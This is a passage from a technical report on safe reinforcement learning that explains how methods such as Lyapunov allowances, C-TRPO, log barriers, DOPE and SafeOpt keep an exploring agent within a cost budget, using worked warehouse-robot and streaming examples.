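The expected future cost of a safe baseline, $V_c^{\pi_0}$, is always such a function. It meets the first condition with equality, because the expected cost from any state is the cost of the current step plus the expected cost from the next state. It meets the second because the baseline's expected total cost is within the budget.

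The agent may now use any policy $\pi$ that meets the first condition in place of $\pi_0$. The baseline qualifies by the definition of $L$, so the permitted set is never empty. To see why every permitted policy meets the budget, we can apply the condition repeatedly along a run:

$$d\ \ge\ L(s_0)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[c(s_0)+L(s_1)]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[c(s_0)+c(s_1)+L(s_2)]\ \ge\dots\ge\ J_c(\pi).$$

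The allowance is zero at the end of the task, so only the costs remain. Unlike CPO's bound, this argument has no error term, and it holds no matter how much $\pi$ differs from the baseline. It also replaces one limit on the whole run with a separate linear condition on the action probabilities in each state.

If $L$ is just the baseline's expected cost, however, no permitted policy can cost more than the baseline from any state, so the margin goes unused. Chow and colleagues therefore add an extra amount $\epsilon(s)\ge 0$ to the cost of each step when they calculate $L$. The expected total of these extras over a run of the baseline must not exceed the margin. In state $s$, a permitted policy can then make the expected allowance at the next step up to $\epsilon(s)$ higher than the baseline would.

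Suppose a warehouse shift has 40 steps and the corridor policy has its margin of 0.08. Spread evenly, that margin adds 0.002 to each step's allowance. If a short cut needs 0.01 more allowance than the baseline's action, the robot can take it 20% of the time.

In their planning algorithms, Chow and colleagues instead choose the extras with the largest sum over all states. This puts the whole margin in the state that the baseline visits least. If the baseline enters one corner of the warehouse on one shift in ten, $\epsilon$ is 0.8 there and zero everywhere else, so the robot can take extra risks only in that corner. The paper's learning algorithms use the even split.

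The permitted set may not contain the best safe policy. Chow and colleagues prove that, with a suitable $L$, the set contains this policy if the baseline is already close enough to it. The condition is strict. For shifts of at most 40 steps, a cost of at most 1 per step and a margin of 0.08, the total variation distance between the two policies could be at most 0.000025 in any state. The condition is also hard to check, because doing so requires a good estimate of the distance to a policy the agent has not yet found.

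The agent recalculates $L$ around each new policy and repeats the process. Chow and colleagues prove that if the current policy is safe, the next one is also safe and performs at least as well. They do not prove that the sequence reaches the best safe policy, though it often came close in their tests.

These results assume that the agent knows the probabilities of moving from each state to the next. When it does not, the learning algorithms train neural networks to estimate the future cost and the number of steps remaining. Errors in these estimates can add up along a run. If the true condition fails by 0.002 in every state, a 40-step shift could exceed the proven cost bound by 0.08, equal to the corridor policy's whole margin.

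The 2018 algorithms also compare the values of individual actions, which is difficult when an action is a continuous quantity such as a steering angle. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) extends the approach to continuous actions.

### A trust region that stops short of the budget

CPO combines a trust region with a separate condition on cost. In C-TRPO, the method of Milosevic and colleagues, the distance between policies already takes cost into account. If the current policy $\pi_k$ has margin $m_k$ and a candidate $\pi$ has margin $m$, the distance is

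$$D_C(\pi_k\|\pi)=D_{KL}(\pi_k\|\pi)+\beta\,\big[\phi(m_k)-\phi(m)-\phi'(m)(m_k-m)\big].$$

The first term is the KL divergence, averaged over the states that the current policy visits. The second is the cost term, where $\beta$ sets its strength and $\phi$ is a convex function that becomes infinitely steep as the margin approaches zero. At each update, the agent picks the policy with the highest predicted reward among those within distance $\delta$.

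With $\phi(m)=-\log m$, the bracket equals $m_k/m-1-\log(m_k/m)$. The value is 0.31 for a candidate with half the current margin, 6.7 for one with a tenth of it and 94 for one with a hundredth. If $\beta$ is 1 and $\delta$ is 0.01, no policy in the trust region has a margin more than about 13% smaller than the current one. The robot's margin of 0.08 could therefore fall to about 0.07 in one update. Later updates could reduce it further but never to zero.

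Milosevic and colleagues prove two theorems about an idealised version of their method in which the policy changes continuously instead of in steps. The first shows that a policy that starts safe stays safe, and the second shows that its reward converges to the highest reward any safe policy can achieve. If several safe policies tie for the highest reward, the policy converges to the one closest to the starting policy under the new distance. The proofs require exact gradients, a policy flexible enough to represent every possible behaviour, and finitely many states and actions.

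The exact distance depends on the candidate's true expected cost, so the practical algorithm replaces that cost with the same kind of prediction CPO uses. It also swaps the two policies in the formula. With $\phi(m)=m\log m$, the choice used in the experiments, the cost term no longer grows without limit after this swap. For a candidate predicted to use up the whole margin, the term equals only $\beta$ times the current margin.

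With a margin of 0.005, for example, the term is at most 0.005 when $\beta$ is 1, which fits inside a trust region of radius 0.01. Like CPO, the algorithm still rejects any policy whose predicted cost exceeds the budget. Its worst-case violation has the same form as CPO's, except that $\delta$ shrinks by the amount of the cost term, because that term takes up part of the update's permitted distance and leaves less for changing the policy. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the two methods become identical.

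A C-TRPO agent can therefore still exceed the budget. When it does, it takes cost-reducing steps like CPO's but continues until the cost falls below a stricter threshold, which was 80% of the budget in the experiments. A robot with a budget of 0.1 collisions per shift would have to get below 0.08 before it could pursue reward again. This margin keeps the next update from pushing the cost straight back over the limit.

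Milosevic and colleagues also tested how much C-TRPO depends on good cost estimates by adding random noise to them for a simulated walking robot. The total violation over training rose with the amount of noise. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) note another drawback in *CSPO*: trust-region methods of this type require matrix inversions that take a lot of computation. C-TRPO needs no more computation than CPO, however.

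### A bonus for keeping a margin

Log-barrier methods leave the distance between policies alone and change the objective. The agent maximises

$$B(\pi)=J_r(\pi)+\eta\,\log\big(d-J_c(\pi)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive number. The logarithm falls to minus infinity as the margin $m=d-J_c(\pi)$ approaches zero. The objective rises fastest in the direction

$$\nabla B=\nabla J_r-\frac{\eta}{m}\,\nabla J_c.$$

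The cost gradient therefore has weight $\eta/m$. With $\eta=0.01$, the weight is only 0.02 at a margin of $m=0.5$, so the agent mostly pursues reward. At $m=0.001$ the weight is 10, and the agent gives up a lot of reward to avoid a small increase in cost.

Milosevic and colleagues object that a term of this kind changes which policy is best, whereas C-TRPO changes only the route to it. The change is small in the warehouse example. With $\eta=0.01$, the best share of shifts in the yard falls from 20% to 19.8%, which leaves a margin of 0.0008 and loses 0.01 parcels per shift, exactly $\eta$. Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, prove more generally that the barrier itself reduces the reward by at most $\eta$ for each cost limit.

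The barrier alone does not keep the agent safe, because a long enough step could jump straight over the boundary. Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prevent this by adapting the step length to the margin. Let $v$ be the rate at which the margin changes in the direction of the step, and let $M$ be a smoothness constant, which limits how quickly that rate can itself change. Their condition is

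$$\ell\ \le\ \frac{m}{2|v|+\sqrt{mM}},$$

where $\ell$ is the length of the step. Such a step reduces the margin by at most $|v|\ell+M\ell^2/2$, and the condition keeps this below $m/2$. At least half of the margin therefore remains after every update. For example, if $|v|$ is 0.4 and $M$ is 2, a margin of 0.08 allows a step of 0.067, and a margin of 0.02 allows a step of only 0.02.

Both papers show that the barrier pushes the policy back when it nears the boundary, so the margin does not keep halving. If it did, learning would soon stop. The margin stays above $\eta$ times a constant, provided that a policy near the boundary can always move in some direction that increases every margin at no less than some fixed rate. Without this assumption, the margin could shrink to the order of $e^{-1/\eta}$, which is practically zero when $\eta$ is 0.01. Even with the assumption, the constant can be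 small. In Ni and Kamgarpour's formula, it is at most about 0.1 for one cost limit and at most 1/8,000 for three.

The agent estimates the margin and the gradients from a limited number of runs, so it cautiously uses a low estimate of the margin and a high estimate of $|v|$ in the step-length condition. If the margin estimate reaches zero, the permitted step is also zero and learning stops.

Errors in the estimated margin matter most near the boundary, because the weight has the margin in its denominator. Suppose the estimate may be off by 0.005. At a true margin of 0.5, the weight of 0.02 hardly changes. At a true margin of 0.01, the weight should be 1 but could come out anywhere from 0.67 to 2. The same problem arises in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), where the margin comes from human judgements.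 In Ni and Kamgarpour's analysis, the number of runs needed for an accurate gradient grows as $1/m^4$, where $m$ is the margin. Halving the margin therefore means 16 times as many runs per update, and cutting it to a tenth means 10,000 times as many.

Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with enough runs, every policy from the first to the last is safe with high probability, and that the final policy is nearly optimal. Getting the final policy's reward within about $\varepsilon$ of the optimum takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^6$ samples, so halving the gap takes about 64 times as much data. A comparable method that guarantees zero violation only on average over training needs about $1/\varepsilon^4$. Ni and Kamgarpour attribute the difference to safe exploration, but they leave open whether a better algorithm or analysis could reduce it.

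Their result on reward also requires a policy that is flexible enough to represent good behaviour and keeps some randomness in its actions. Common policies for choosing among a fixed list of actions fail the second condition as they become deterministic, so the designer has to prevent this. Without such conditions, Usmanova and colleagues guarantee only a policy that small changes can't improve, which may be far from the best one.

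### Shortening an update until it is safe

Cao and Borrelli (2025), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, work directly with the parameters $\theta$ of a neural network. The network adds a correction to the output of a simple baseline controller that engineers have certified. Its last layer starts at zero, so the first policy matches the baseline exactly. They borrowed this idea from low-rank adaptation, which fine-tunes large models with small add-ons that have no effect at first.

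They describe safety with a number $g(\theta)$ that must not exceed zero. The agent can measure $g$ for a given policy but has no formula for it. If a constant $K$ limits how quickly the slope of $g$ can change, then for any parameter change $x$,

$$g(\theta+x)\le g(\theta)+\nabla g(\theta)^\top x+\tfrac K2\|x\|^2.$$

A change is safe if the right-hand side is at most zero. The slope $\nabla g$ is unknown, so the agent bounds the middle term using measurements of $g$ at recent parameter settings. It considers only combinations of recent parameter changes. Among the combinations that meet the safety condition, it picks the one closest to the step it would have taken without the safety limit.

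Suppose the current policy's cost is 0.08 below the limit and the full learning step would put it 0.12 above. If $g$ changed linearly along the step, the agent could take 40% of it. If $K\|x\|^2$ is 0.04 for the full step, allowing for curvature reduces this to 35%.

The safety proof is by induction. The first policy is safe, and every permitted change from a safe policy leads to another safe one. Leaving the parameters unchanged is always permitted, so the agent always has at least one permitted option. A permitted change remains permitted when shortened, so the agent can shorten it until it improves the objective.

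For control problems, Cao and Borrelli use the baseline's future cost much as Chow and colleagues do. Their test requires that if the robot takes one action from the new policy and then follows the baseline forever, the total control cost exceeds the baseline's own by no more than a small tolerance. They prove that a policy that passes this test in every relevant state remains stable, but the proof covers only linear systems without noise.

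In one experiment, the network learned to imitate a deliberately bad expert that controlled the position and speed of a simple simulated object. The expert failed to bring the object to its target from some starting points where the baseline succeeded. The learned policy became more like the expert but still reached the target from the starting points where the baseline did.

The true value of $K$ is unknown, so the algorithm starts with the steepest slope in its recent measurements and raises this estimate when new data contradict it. Cao and Borrelli acknowledge that the starting estimate is optimistic. An update can therefore be unsafe before new data show that the estimate was too low. In the control experiment, the agent also checked safety only on a 50 by 50 grid of states, so it could have missed a problem between grid points.

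The algorithm measures $g$ for the full learning step before it decides how much of that step to keep. This does no harm in a simulator or with an accurate model, but if the only way to measure $g$ is to run the policy on a real machine, the agent has to run the policy produced by the full step, which may be unsafe.

### How estimates weaken the guarantees

All four methods require an estimate of how far a policy is from the limit, and estimates from small samples are unreliable. Suppose a policy causes 0.12 collisions per shift against a limit of 0.1, and a shift can have at most one collision. In about a third of samples of 100 shifts, the robot would record 10 collisions or fewer and the policy would look safe. The robot would need about 3,500 shifts to estimate a rate near 0.1 to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, and about 350,000 to estimate it to within 0.001.

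The best policies often have costs close to the limit, so an agent needs its most precise estimates as it approaches the best policy. The table compares what each safety proof assumes is known with what the agent actually uses.

| Method | The safety proof treats as known | The learning agent uses |
|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov allowance | How each action changes the state, and the baseline's future cost from every state | Neural network estimates of future cost and remaining steps |
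| C-TRPO | Exact costs and gradients, with the policy changing continuously | Predictions from the current policy's runs, with steps of finite size |
| Log barrier | Smoothness constants and limits on the noise in the data | Estimates of margins and gradients, with an allowance for error |
| Weight-space projection | Exact measurements of safety, and smoothness constants | Measurements on selected test cases, and constants guessed from recent updates |

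Only the log-barrier proofs cover an agent that works from noisy samples. The allowance for error has to hold at every update, because one bad estimate could produce an unsafe policy. To keep the chance of any failure in 1,000 updates to 5%, the chance at each update can be at most 0.005%. The number of runs needed grows only logarithmically as the tolerated probability shrinks, so this stricter tolerance requires about 3.3 times as many runs per update as a 5% tolerance would.

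The smoothness constant $M$ is a bigger obstacle. Ni and Kamgarpour calculate a value that is certain to be large enough, and it grows as $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. With a discount factor of 0.99 and both of their constants for the policy's own smoothness set to a moderate value of 1, $M$ is 20,000. At a margin of 0.08, the step can be no longer than 0.002, even in a direction that does not change the cost at first. A smaller $M$ would allow longer steps, but the proof no longer applies if $M$ is below the true value.

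## Proofs for small finite problems with a known safe baseline

The log-barrier proofs need a smoothness constant that is hard to know in practice. An agent with few states and actions can instead count how often it has tried each action in each state and calculate how wrong its estimates might still be. If it also has a safe baseline with a known cost, it can stay within the limit in every episode, with high probability, and still approach the best safe policy. But this can take a lot of data. For a problem with only 21 states, one of these proofs requires the agent to repeat the baseline for roughly half a million episodes before it tries anything else.

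### Learning by counting

Bura and colleagues test their algorithm, DOPE, on a small video-streaming problem. A wireless base station sends packets to a device, which stores up to 20 of them in a buffer and plays them out. The state is the number of packets in the buffer. At each of the 10 steps in an episode, the agent chooses between a fast service, which delivers a packet with probability 0.9, and a slow one, which delivers a packet with probability 0.1. Each use of the fast service costs 1, and the budget is 5 per episode. The agent loses a point at every step where the buffer is empty, because the video may stall.

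Let $S$ be the number of states, $A$ the number of actions, $H$ the number of steps in an episode (in the section on CPO, $H$ was a matrix) and $K$ the number of episodes. The agent keeps a count $n$ for each combination of state, action and step, which makes 21 × 2 × 10 = 420 counts for the streaming problem. It also records the average reward, the average cost and how often each next state followed for each combination.

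A confidence interval then states how far an average may be from the truth. For costs and rewards, DOPE uses

$$\beta_c=\sqrt{\frac{2\log(6SAHK/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\delta$ is again a tolerated probability of error. The logarithm makes the intervals wide enough to hold for all combinations and all episodes at once. In a run of a million episodes with $\delta=0.05$, the streaming agent knows a cost to within 0.7 after 100 visits and to within 0.07 after 10,000.

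For an estimated probability $\hat p$ of moving to a particular next state, the interval is

$$\beta_p=\sqrt{\frac{4\hat p(1-\hat p)L}{n}}+\frac{14L}{3n},\qquad L=\log\frac{2SAHK}{\delta}.$$

If $\hat p$ is 0.9, the interval is ±0.04 after 10,000 visits. After 100 visits it is wider than ±1, so it rules out no possible value. The models whose transition probabilities all lie within these intervals form the set of plausible models, written $\mathcal P_k$ in episode $k$.

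### Why optimism alone breaks the budget

A standard way to explore is to assume the best about anything uncertain. The agent then either earns a high reward or learns that its assumption was wrong. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) extends this idea to problems with a cost limit. Its algorithm, OptCMDP, lowers every cost estimate by the width of its confidence interval. In each episode, it chooses the policy and plausible model that together give the highest predicted reward within the cost limit. Lowering the estimates ensures that the agent never mistakenly rules out the best safe policy for exceeding the limit.

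Many unsafe policies also appear to meet the limit. In the warehouse example, the corridor causes 0.02 collisions per shift and the yard causes 0.42, while the limit is 0.1. Suppose the robot knows the corridor's figure exactly, and its estimate for the yard is correct but uncertain. The table shows how often it would choose the yard if it assumed the lowest plausible figure for the yard, and if it assumed the highest.

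| Uncertainty about the yard | Share of shifts in the yard, assuming the lowest cost | True collisions per shift | Share of shifts in the yard, assuming the highest cost | True collisions per shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.3 | 80% | 0.34 | 11% | 0.066 |
| ±0.1 | 27% | 0.127 | 16% | 0.084 |
| ±0.01 | 20.5% | 0.102 | 19.5% | 0.098 |

Both robots approach the best share of 20%, but the optimistic one is over the limit the whole way.

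Efroni and colleagues prove that OptCMDP's total violation over $K$ episodes grows no faster than $\sqrt K$, up to logarithmic factors. The average violation per episode therefore shrinks towards zero, though the total may keep rising. They count only the excess in each episode that goes over the limit, so episodes under the limit do not offset it. For two faster variants, which penalize cost with an adjustable weight, they could prove only a weaker result that allows such offsetting. Under that measure, if the limit were 0.1 collisions per episode, a robot that alternated between 0.2 collisions and none would have a violation of zero.

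### Adding pessimism about cost

Liu and colleagues keep the optimistic reward estimates but use pessimistic cost estimates. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, raises each cost estimate by $1+HS$ times the width of a confidence interval. It runs only the baseline until the raised estimate of the baseline's cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the budget. For the warehouse robot, this midpoint is 0.06. After that, policies close to the baseline are also permitted, and the agent runs the permitted policy with the highest optimistic reward.

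The best safe policy often uses the whole budget, so adding any pessimistic margin to its estimated cost rules it out. An agent that chose the best of the remaining policies might then never collect the data needed to show that the excluded policy is safe. OptPess-LP and DOPE therefore both add a bonus to the reward of actions that the agent has rarely tried.

The size of the bonus comes from an argument about mixing policies. Suppose the streaming baseline has a true cost of 1 and a raised cost of 2, while the best safe policy has a true cost of 5 and a raised cost of 8. A policy that chooses between them by coin toss has a raised cost of 5, so the agent may run it. Compared with the best safe policy, the mixture loses half of the reward difference, which is at most 5 points because an episode has 10 steps. The bonus must cover this loss, and $H/m$ points of reward for each unit of added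 cost is enough, where $m$ is the baseline's margin. Here $H/m$ is 2.5 and the mixture has an average added cost of 2, so the bonus is 5 points. The agent's optimistic forecast is then never below the reward of the best safe policy, even while the agent can't yet run that policy.

### How DOPE works

DOPE stands for "doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration". It is optimistic about the model as well as the reward. Its inputs include the baseline policy $\pi_0$, the baseline's exact expected cost and the budget $d$. In each episode:

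1. The agent updates its counts, its averages and the set $\mathcal P_k$ of plausible models.
2. It raises the estimated cost $\hat c$ of each combination of state, action and step to
$$\bar c=\hat c+\beta_c+H\sum_{s'}\beta_p(s').$$
3. It raises the estimated reward $\hat r$ to
$$\bar r=\hat r+\frac{3H}{m}\beta_c+\frac{H^2}{m}\sum_{s'}\beta_p(s').$$
4. In the first $K_0$ episodes, it runs the baseline. After that, it runs the policy $\pi_k$ that solves
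$$\max_{\pi,\;P'\in\mathcal P_k}\;J_{\bar r}(\pi;P')\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{\bar c}(\pi;P')\le d,$$
where $J(\pi;P')$ is the expected total if the world behaves according to model $P'$.

In step 4, the agent has to choose a policy and a model together. It can do this by solving a linear programme, which standard software handles reliably. The unknowns are the probabilities, at each step, of being in state $s$, taking action $a$ and ending up in state $s'$. Total reward and total cost are weighted sums of these probabilities. Further linear conditions keep each next-state probability inside its interval and ensure that the total probability of entering a state at one step equals the total probability of leaving it at the next. To recover the policy, the agent divides the probability of being in a state and taking a given action by the total probability of being in that state.

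The streaming problem has 8,820 such unknowns. OptPess-LP needs only 420 because it uses just the average model, but in exchange it has to add much more to the cost. After 10,000 visits to a combination, it adds about 11 to the cost of that step, compared with 2.4 to 3.8 for DOPE. Even DOPE's addition is useless at that point, because the true cost of a step is at most 1.

### Why every policy stays within the budget

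The safety proof assumes that every interval contains the true value, which happens with probability at least $1-5\delta$. To be 95% sure of safety throughout, the designer sets $\delta$ to 0.01.

During the first $K_0$ episodes, the agent is safe because the baseline is. Afterwards it chooses a policy $\pi_k$ together with a model $P_k$ that is probably too favourable, and the true model $P$ may lead to higher costs. The proof shows that the additions to cost make up for this:

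$$J_c(\pi_k;P)\;\le\;J_c(\pi_k;P_k)+H\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_h\sum_{s'}\beta_p(s')\Big]\;\le\;J_{\bar c}(\pi_k;P_k)\;\le\;d.$$

The first inequality bounds how much a wrong model can change the cost. At any step, $P$ and $P_k$ each lie within $\beta_p$ of the estimated probabilities, so they send at most $\sum\beta_p$ of the probability to different next states. Arriving in a different state changes the remaining cost by at most $H$, since no step costs more than 1. The second inequality replaces the true costs with the highest plausible ones, which gives the raised cost from step 2. The last inequality is the constraint in the linear programme.

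This argument does not depend on how similar $\pi_k$ is to the baseline or to the previous policy. If the data support it, DOPE can switch to a completely different policy in one episode, which CPO's trust region would prevent.

### The length of the baseline phase

At the start the intervals are so wide that even the baseline fails the cost test, although the agent knows that it is safe. Bura and colleagues calculate how long this can last. As long as the baseline fails, the uncertainty along an average run of it exceeds the margin $m$. If it fails for $K_0$ episodes in a row, the uncertainties add up to more than $K_0m$. But intervals shrink as counts rise, and the sum cannot exceed the order of $S\sqrt{AH^4K_0}$. Putting the two together gives

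$$K_0\;\approx\;\frac{S^2AH^4}{m^2},$$

apart from constants and logarithms. For the streaming problem with a baseline cost of 1, this is 441 × 2 × 10,000 / 16, or about 550,000 episodes. A baseline closer to the budget makes the phase much longer:

| Baseline cost (budget 5) | Margin | Episodes, before constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 436,000 |
| 1 | 4 | 551,000 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.2 million |
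| 4 | 1 | 8.8 million |
| 4.9 | 0.1 | 882 million |

For OptPess-LP, the corresponding formula contains $S^3$ and gives about 46 million episodes at a baseline cost of 1. The algorithm could not leave the baseline in a run of a million episodes, because even a combination that occurred in every episode would still have 1.1 added to its cost. Over 10 steps, this adds 11, more than twice the budget.

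DOPE's regret over $K$ episodes is at most of the order

$$\frac{SH^3\sqrt{AK}}{m}.$$

In the streaming problem, this bound is about $7{,}400\sqrt K$ points. An agent can never lose more than 10 points per episode, so the bound is informative only when $7{,}400\sqrt K$ is less than $10K$, which again takes about 550,000 episodes. After 55 million episodes, the average loss is at most about one point per episode. The OptPess-LP bound is larger by a factor of $\sqrt S$, which is 4.6 here.

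### DOPE's own experiments

Bura and colleagues compared the algorithms on three simulated problems and averaged the results over 20 runs. The problems were video streaming, a circle of three states, and a shop that orders stock each day for a week and can store six items. Each baseline was the best policy for a budget 10% or 20% of the real one.

DOPE and OptPess-LP never exceeded the budget. OptCMDP exceeded it on all three problems, but lost the least reward on the streaming and stock problems because it could explore unsafely. DOPE's regret rose linearly while it ran the baseline, then levelled off, as expected from the theorem. OptPess-LP kept running the baseline for very long stretches, and its regret on the stock problem had not begun to level off by the end. The regret of AlwaysSafe, an earlier heuristic that the researchers could test only on the circle, did not level off either.

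They also varied the baseline. Less cautious baselines led to somewhat lower regret, although the formula for $K_0$ gives them a longer baseline phase. The formula gives only the number of episodes in that phase and does not include the baseline's reward. A baseline that uses more of the budget usually earns more reward, so each episode of running it adds less regret.

The method does not extend easily beyond these tiny problems. Ten sensors with ten possible readings each give ten billion states, and the agent would have to visit the relevant ones thousands of times. Bura and colleagues also warn that a guarantee on expected cost still lets a system enter harmful states a small fraction of the time, which might be unacceptable in a power grid.

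### Exploring from the first episode

The agent does not need a long baseline phase to stay safe. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, have it choose at random, before each episode, between the baseline and an exploratory policy. If $U$ is the highest plausible cost of the exploratory policy and exceeds the budget, the agent runs the baseline with probability

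$$\psi=\frac{U-d}{U-J_c(\pi_0)}.$$

The expected cost before the draw is then at most $d$. In the first episode, the agent has no data, so it sets $U$ to the largest possible cost. For the warehouse robot, this gives the rule from the beginning of the report, which is to take an unknown route on about one shift in twelve. The streaming agent could act entirely at random in 44% of episodes from the start. As the intervals shrink, $U$ falls and the agent needs the baseline less often.

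The guarantee applies to the average over the draw. When the draw selects the exploratory policy, that episode's expected cost may be well over the budget. This satisfies an expected-cost limit, but not a requirement that every selected policy be safe on its own.

Li and colleagues designed the method for tasks with several rewards, such as speed and energy use, which the user weights by importance. The agent runs a main policy, plus an auxiliary policy for each reward, all with the same safeguard. They prove that, with high probability, no policy violates the limit and the final policy's shortfall shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ episodes. Despite the early exploration, their bound grows as $1/m^2$ as the margin $m$ shrinks, faster than DOPE's regret, which grows as $1/m$.

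They also remove the assumption that the agent knows the baseline's cost. The agent first repeats the baseline until its average cost is clearly below the limit. In a streaming run of a million episodes with $\delta=0.05$, this would take at most about 900 episodes. This is much quicker than DOPE's baseline phase because the agent estimates a single number, not a model of the whole environment. If the agent has to find a safe policy first, the total violation is bounded but not zero, as in the work of Liu and colleagues.

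### The price of a strict limit

Some of the data requirement is unavoidable. Vaswani and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, consider an agent that must find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe reward and may not exceed the cost limit even slightly. They prove that any algorithm needs at least on the order of

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\,\zeta^2\,\varepsilon^2}$$

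samples, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\zeta$ is the largest margin that any policy has. They also give an algorithm that needs no more than this, apart from logarithms.

Their agent can sample any state and action at will. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) shows that the lower bound also holds for an agent that has to reach states by acting. For episodes of $H$ steps, its algorithm needs on the order of $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ samples under a strict limit. If the final policy may exceed the limit slightly, the algorithm needs on the order of $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ samples, no more than for a task without a cost limit.

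The strict limit therefore multiplies the data by about $(H/\zeta)^2$. In the streaming problem, a policy that never uses the fast service has zero cost, so $\zeta$ equals the full budget of 5 and the factor is 4. With a budget of 0.5, the factor would be 400, because the agent has little room for error when all safe policies are close to the limit.

These results concern only the policy at the end of learning. An agent that explores safely faces the same lower bound, with the added restriction that it can collect data only with safe policies. DOPE's regret bound guarantees an average loss of $\varepsilon$ after a number of episodes that grows with $S^2$, whereas the lower bound grows with $S$. It remains open whether a better algorithm for safe exploration could avoid the extra factor of $S$.

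### Exploring before the reward is known

A designer may want to explore once and choose the goal later. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* presents SWEET, a method for this. During exploration, the agent receives no reward and must keep its cost within a limit. Afterwards, it must be able to calculate a nearly optimal policy without further trials, for any reward and any new cost limit that leaves enough margin.

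Like OptPess-LP, SWEET runs the baseline until it has enough data to show that other policies are safe. From the policies it can show to be safe, it then selects the one whose results the current model predicts least reliably. At a few steps it sometimes acts at random, to try actions the policy would never choose. An episode costs at most 1, so acting at random with probability 0.01 at each of two steps raises the expected cost by at most 0.02. To stay within a limit of 0.1, the agent therefore considers only policies whose highest plausible cost is at most 0.08. It stops exploring when no permitted policy has an uncertainty above a set threshold.

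Up to constant factors, SWEET needs as many episodes as the best methods for reward-free exploration without a cost limit. This is consistent with the lower bound for strict limits for two reasons. Reward-free exploration already requires data on everything that a later goal might need, and SWEET assumes that every cost limit leaves at least some fixed margin, which excludes the cases in which the lower bound becomes arbitrarily large.

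*Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape* (Bossens and Bishop, 2022) presents E4, an algorithm that treats a state as known once the agent has visited it often enough. E4 calculates one policy for earning reward in known states, one for reaching unknown states, and one for escaping back to known states. For each policy, it assumes the worst model that fits the data. Bossens and Bishop prove that E4 finds a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time and satisfies the cost limit throughout learning. The escape policy resembles the fallback rules that later methods apply during an episode.

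### Methods that protect reward instead of limiting cost

Two related methods also rely on a trusted baseline but guarantee only that the agent earns about as much reward as the baseline. One, SPIBB, comes from *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019). It learns from a fixed set of records and does no exploring. If the records contain fewer than a set number of examples of an action in a state, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. It gives the remaining probability to whichever other action looks best. Suppose a robot's records contain 400 left turns at a junction and 3 right turns, and the baseline turns right 1% of the time. The new policy also turns right 1% of the time, even if all three right turns went well. With high probability, the new policy is at most slightly worse than the baseline.

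The other method, conservative exploration, does learn by acting. Garcelon and colleagues (2020) require the agent's total reward to stay above a fixed share of what the baseline would have collected by then. The agent builds up a margin by running the baseline and uses it to experiment. If the corridor policy delivers 6 parcels a shift and the agent may fall 10% behind, 100 corridor shifts allow for 11 shifts with no deliveries. Efroni and colleagues report that algorithms of this type perform poorly in practice because they are too cautious. The version for reinforcement learning also assumes that the agent can always get from any state to any other, an assumption that Moldovan and Abbeel rejected for physical systems.

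Protecting reward may be enough if the only possible harm is poor performance, but it is not enough in the warehouse. Given enough data, either method would switch to the yard policy for its extra parcels, because neither accounts for collisions.

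## Proofs that the set of policies known to be safe can grow

DOPE learns about each combination of state and action separately, so visiting one gives it no information about the others. This works for a buffer with 21 states, but not for a robot that can drive at 1.00 metres per second, 1.01, or any speed in between, because DOPE would have infinitely many combinations to learn about. Another family of methods assumes that similar actions have similar effects, so each measurement also gives information about nearby actions. With this assumption, researchers can prove how far the certified set will grow from a safe start.

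In these methods, the agent starts with a set of policies certified as safe, which includes the safe baseline. To enlarge the set, it works out which models of the environment fit the data so far and certifies the policies whose expected cost is within the budget under every one of those models. It then runs the certified policy from which it expects to learn the most, and the new data rule out more models. When it expects to learn little from any certified policy, it stops exploring and runs the certified policy with the highest reward.

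### Certifying one setting from another

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, a version of this loop for a simpler problem in which the algorithm only chooses settings and no trial affects the next. In one application, the aim is to find a pattern of electrical stimulation that helps patients recover from spinal cord injuries without ever causing pain. Every setting $x$ that the algorithm tries must have a value $f(x)$ of at least a threshold $h$. This value measures both benefit and safety, so there is no separate cost.

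SafeOpt needs a seed set of safe settings and a Lipschitz constant $L$, which is a limit on how fast the value can change from one setting to the next. If $\ell_t(x)$ is the lowest plausible value at $x$ after $t$ trials, the certified set is

$$S_t=\{x' : \ell_t(x)-L\,|x-x'|\ge h\ \text{ for some } x\in S_{t-1}\}.$$

Suppose a warehouse has a sorting machine with a dial for its speed. Its safety value is the gap between its vibration and the most vibration it can withstand, so the threshold is 0. Engineers have tested setting 0 and found a safety value of 2. If $L$ is 4, the value cannot fall below 0 within a distance of 2/4, so every setting up to 0.5 is safe. They then try 0.5 and measure a value of 1, which extends the safe set by 1/4, to 0.75. A value of 0.5 at that setting would extend it to 0.875.

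In this example, the true value falls in a straight line and reaches zero at setting 1. Each measurement at the edge of the set halves the remaining distance to 1, so the set approaches 1 but never passes it. Suppose the machine resonates between 1 and 1.2 but runs smoothly above 1.2, where it also sorts twice as fast. The operator could turn the dial straight to 1.5, skipping the settings in between. But 1.5 is at least 0.5 away from every setting the operator can certify, and only a value of 2 or more would certify a setting that far away, while the values near the edge are close to zero. The operator can therefore never prove from this starting point that the faster settings are safe, even though they are.

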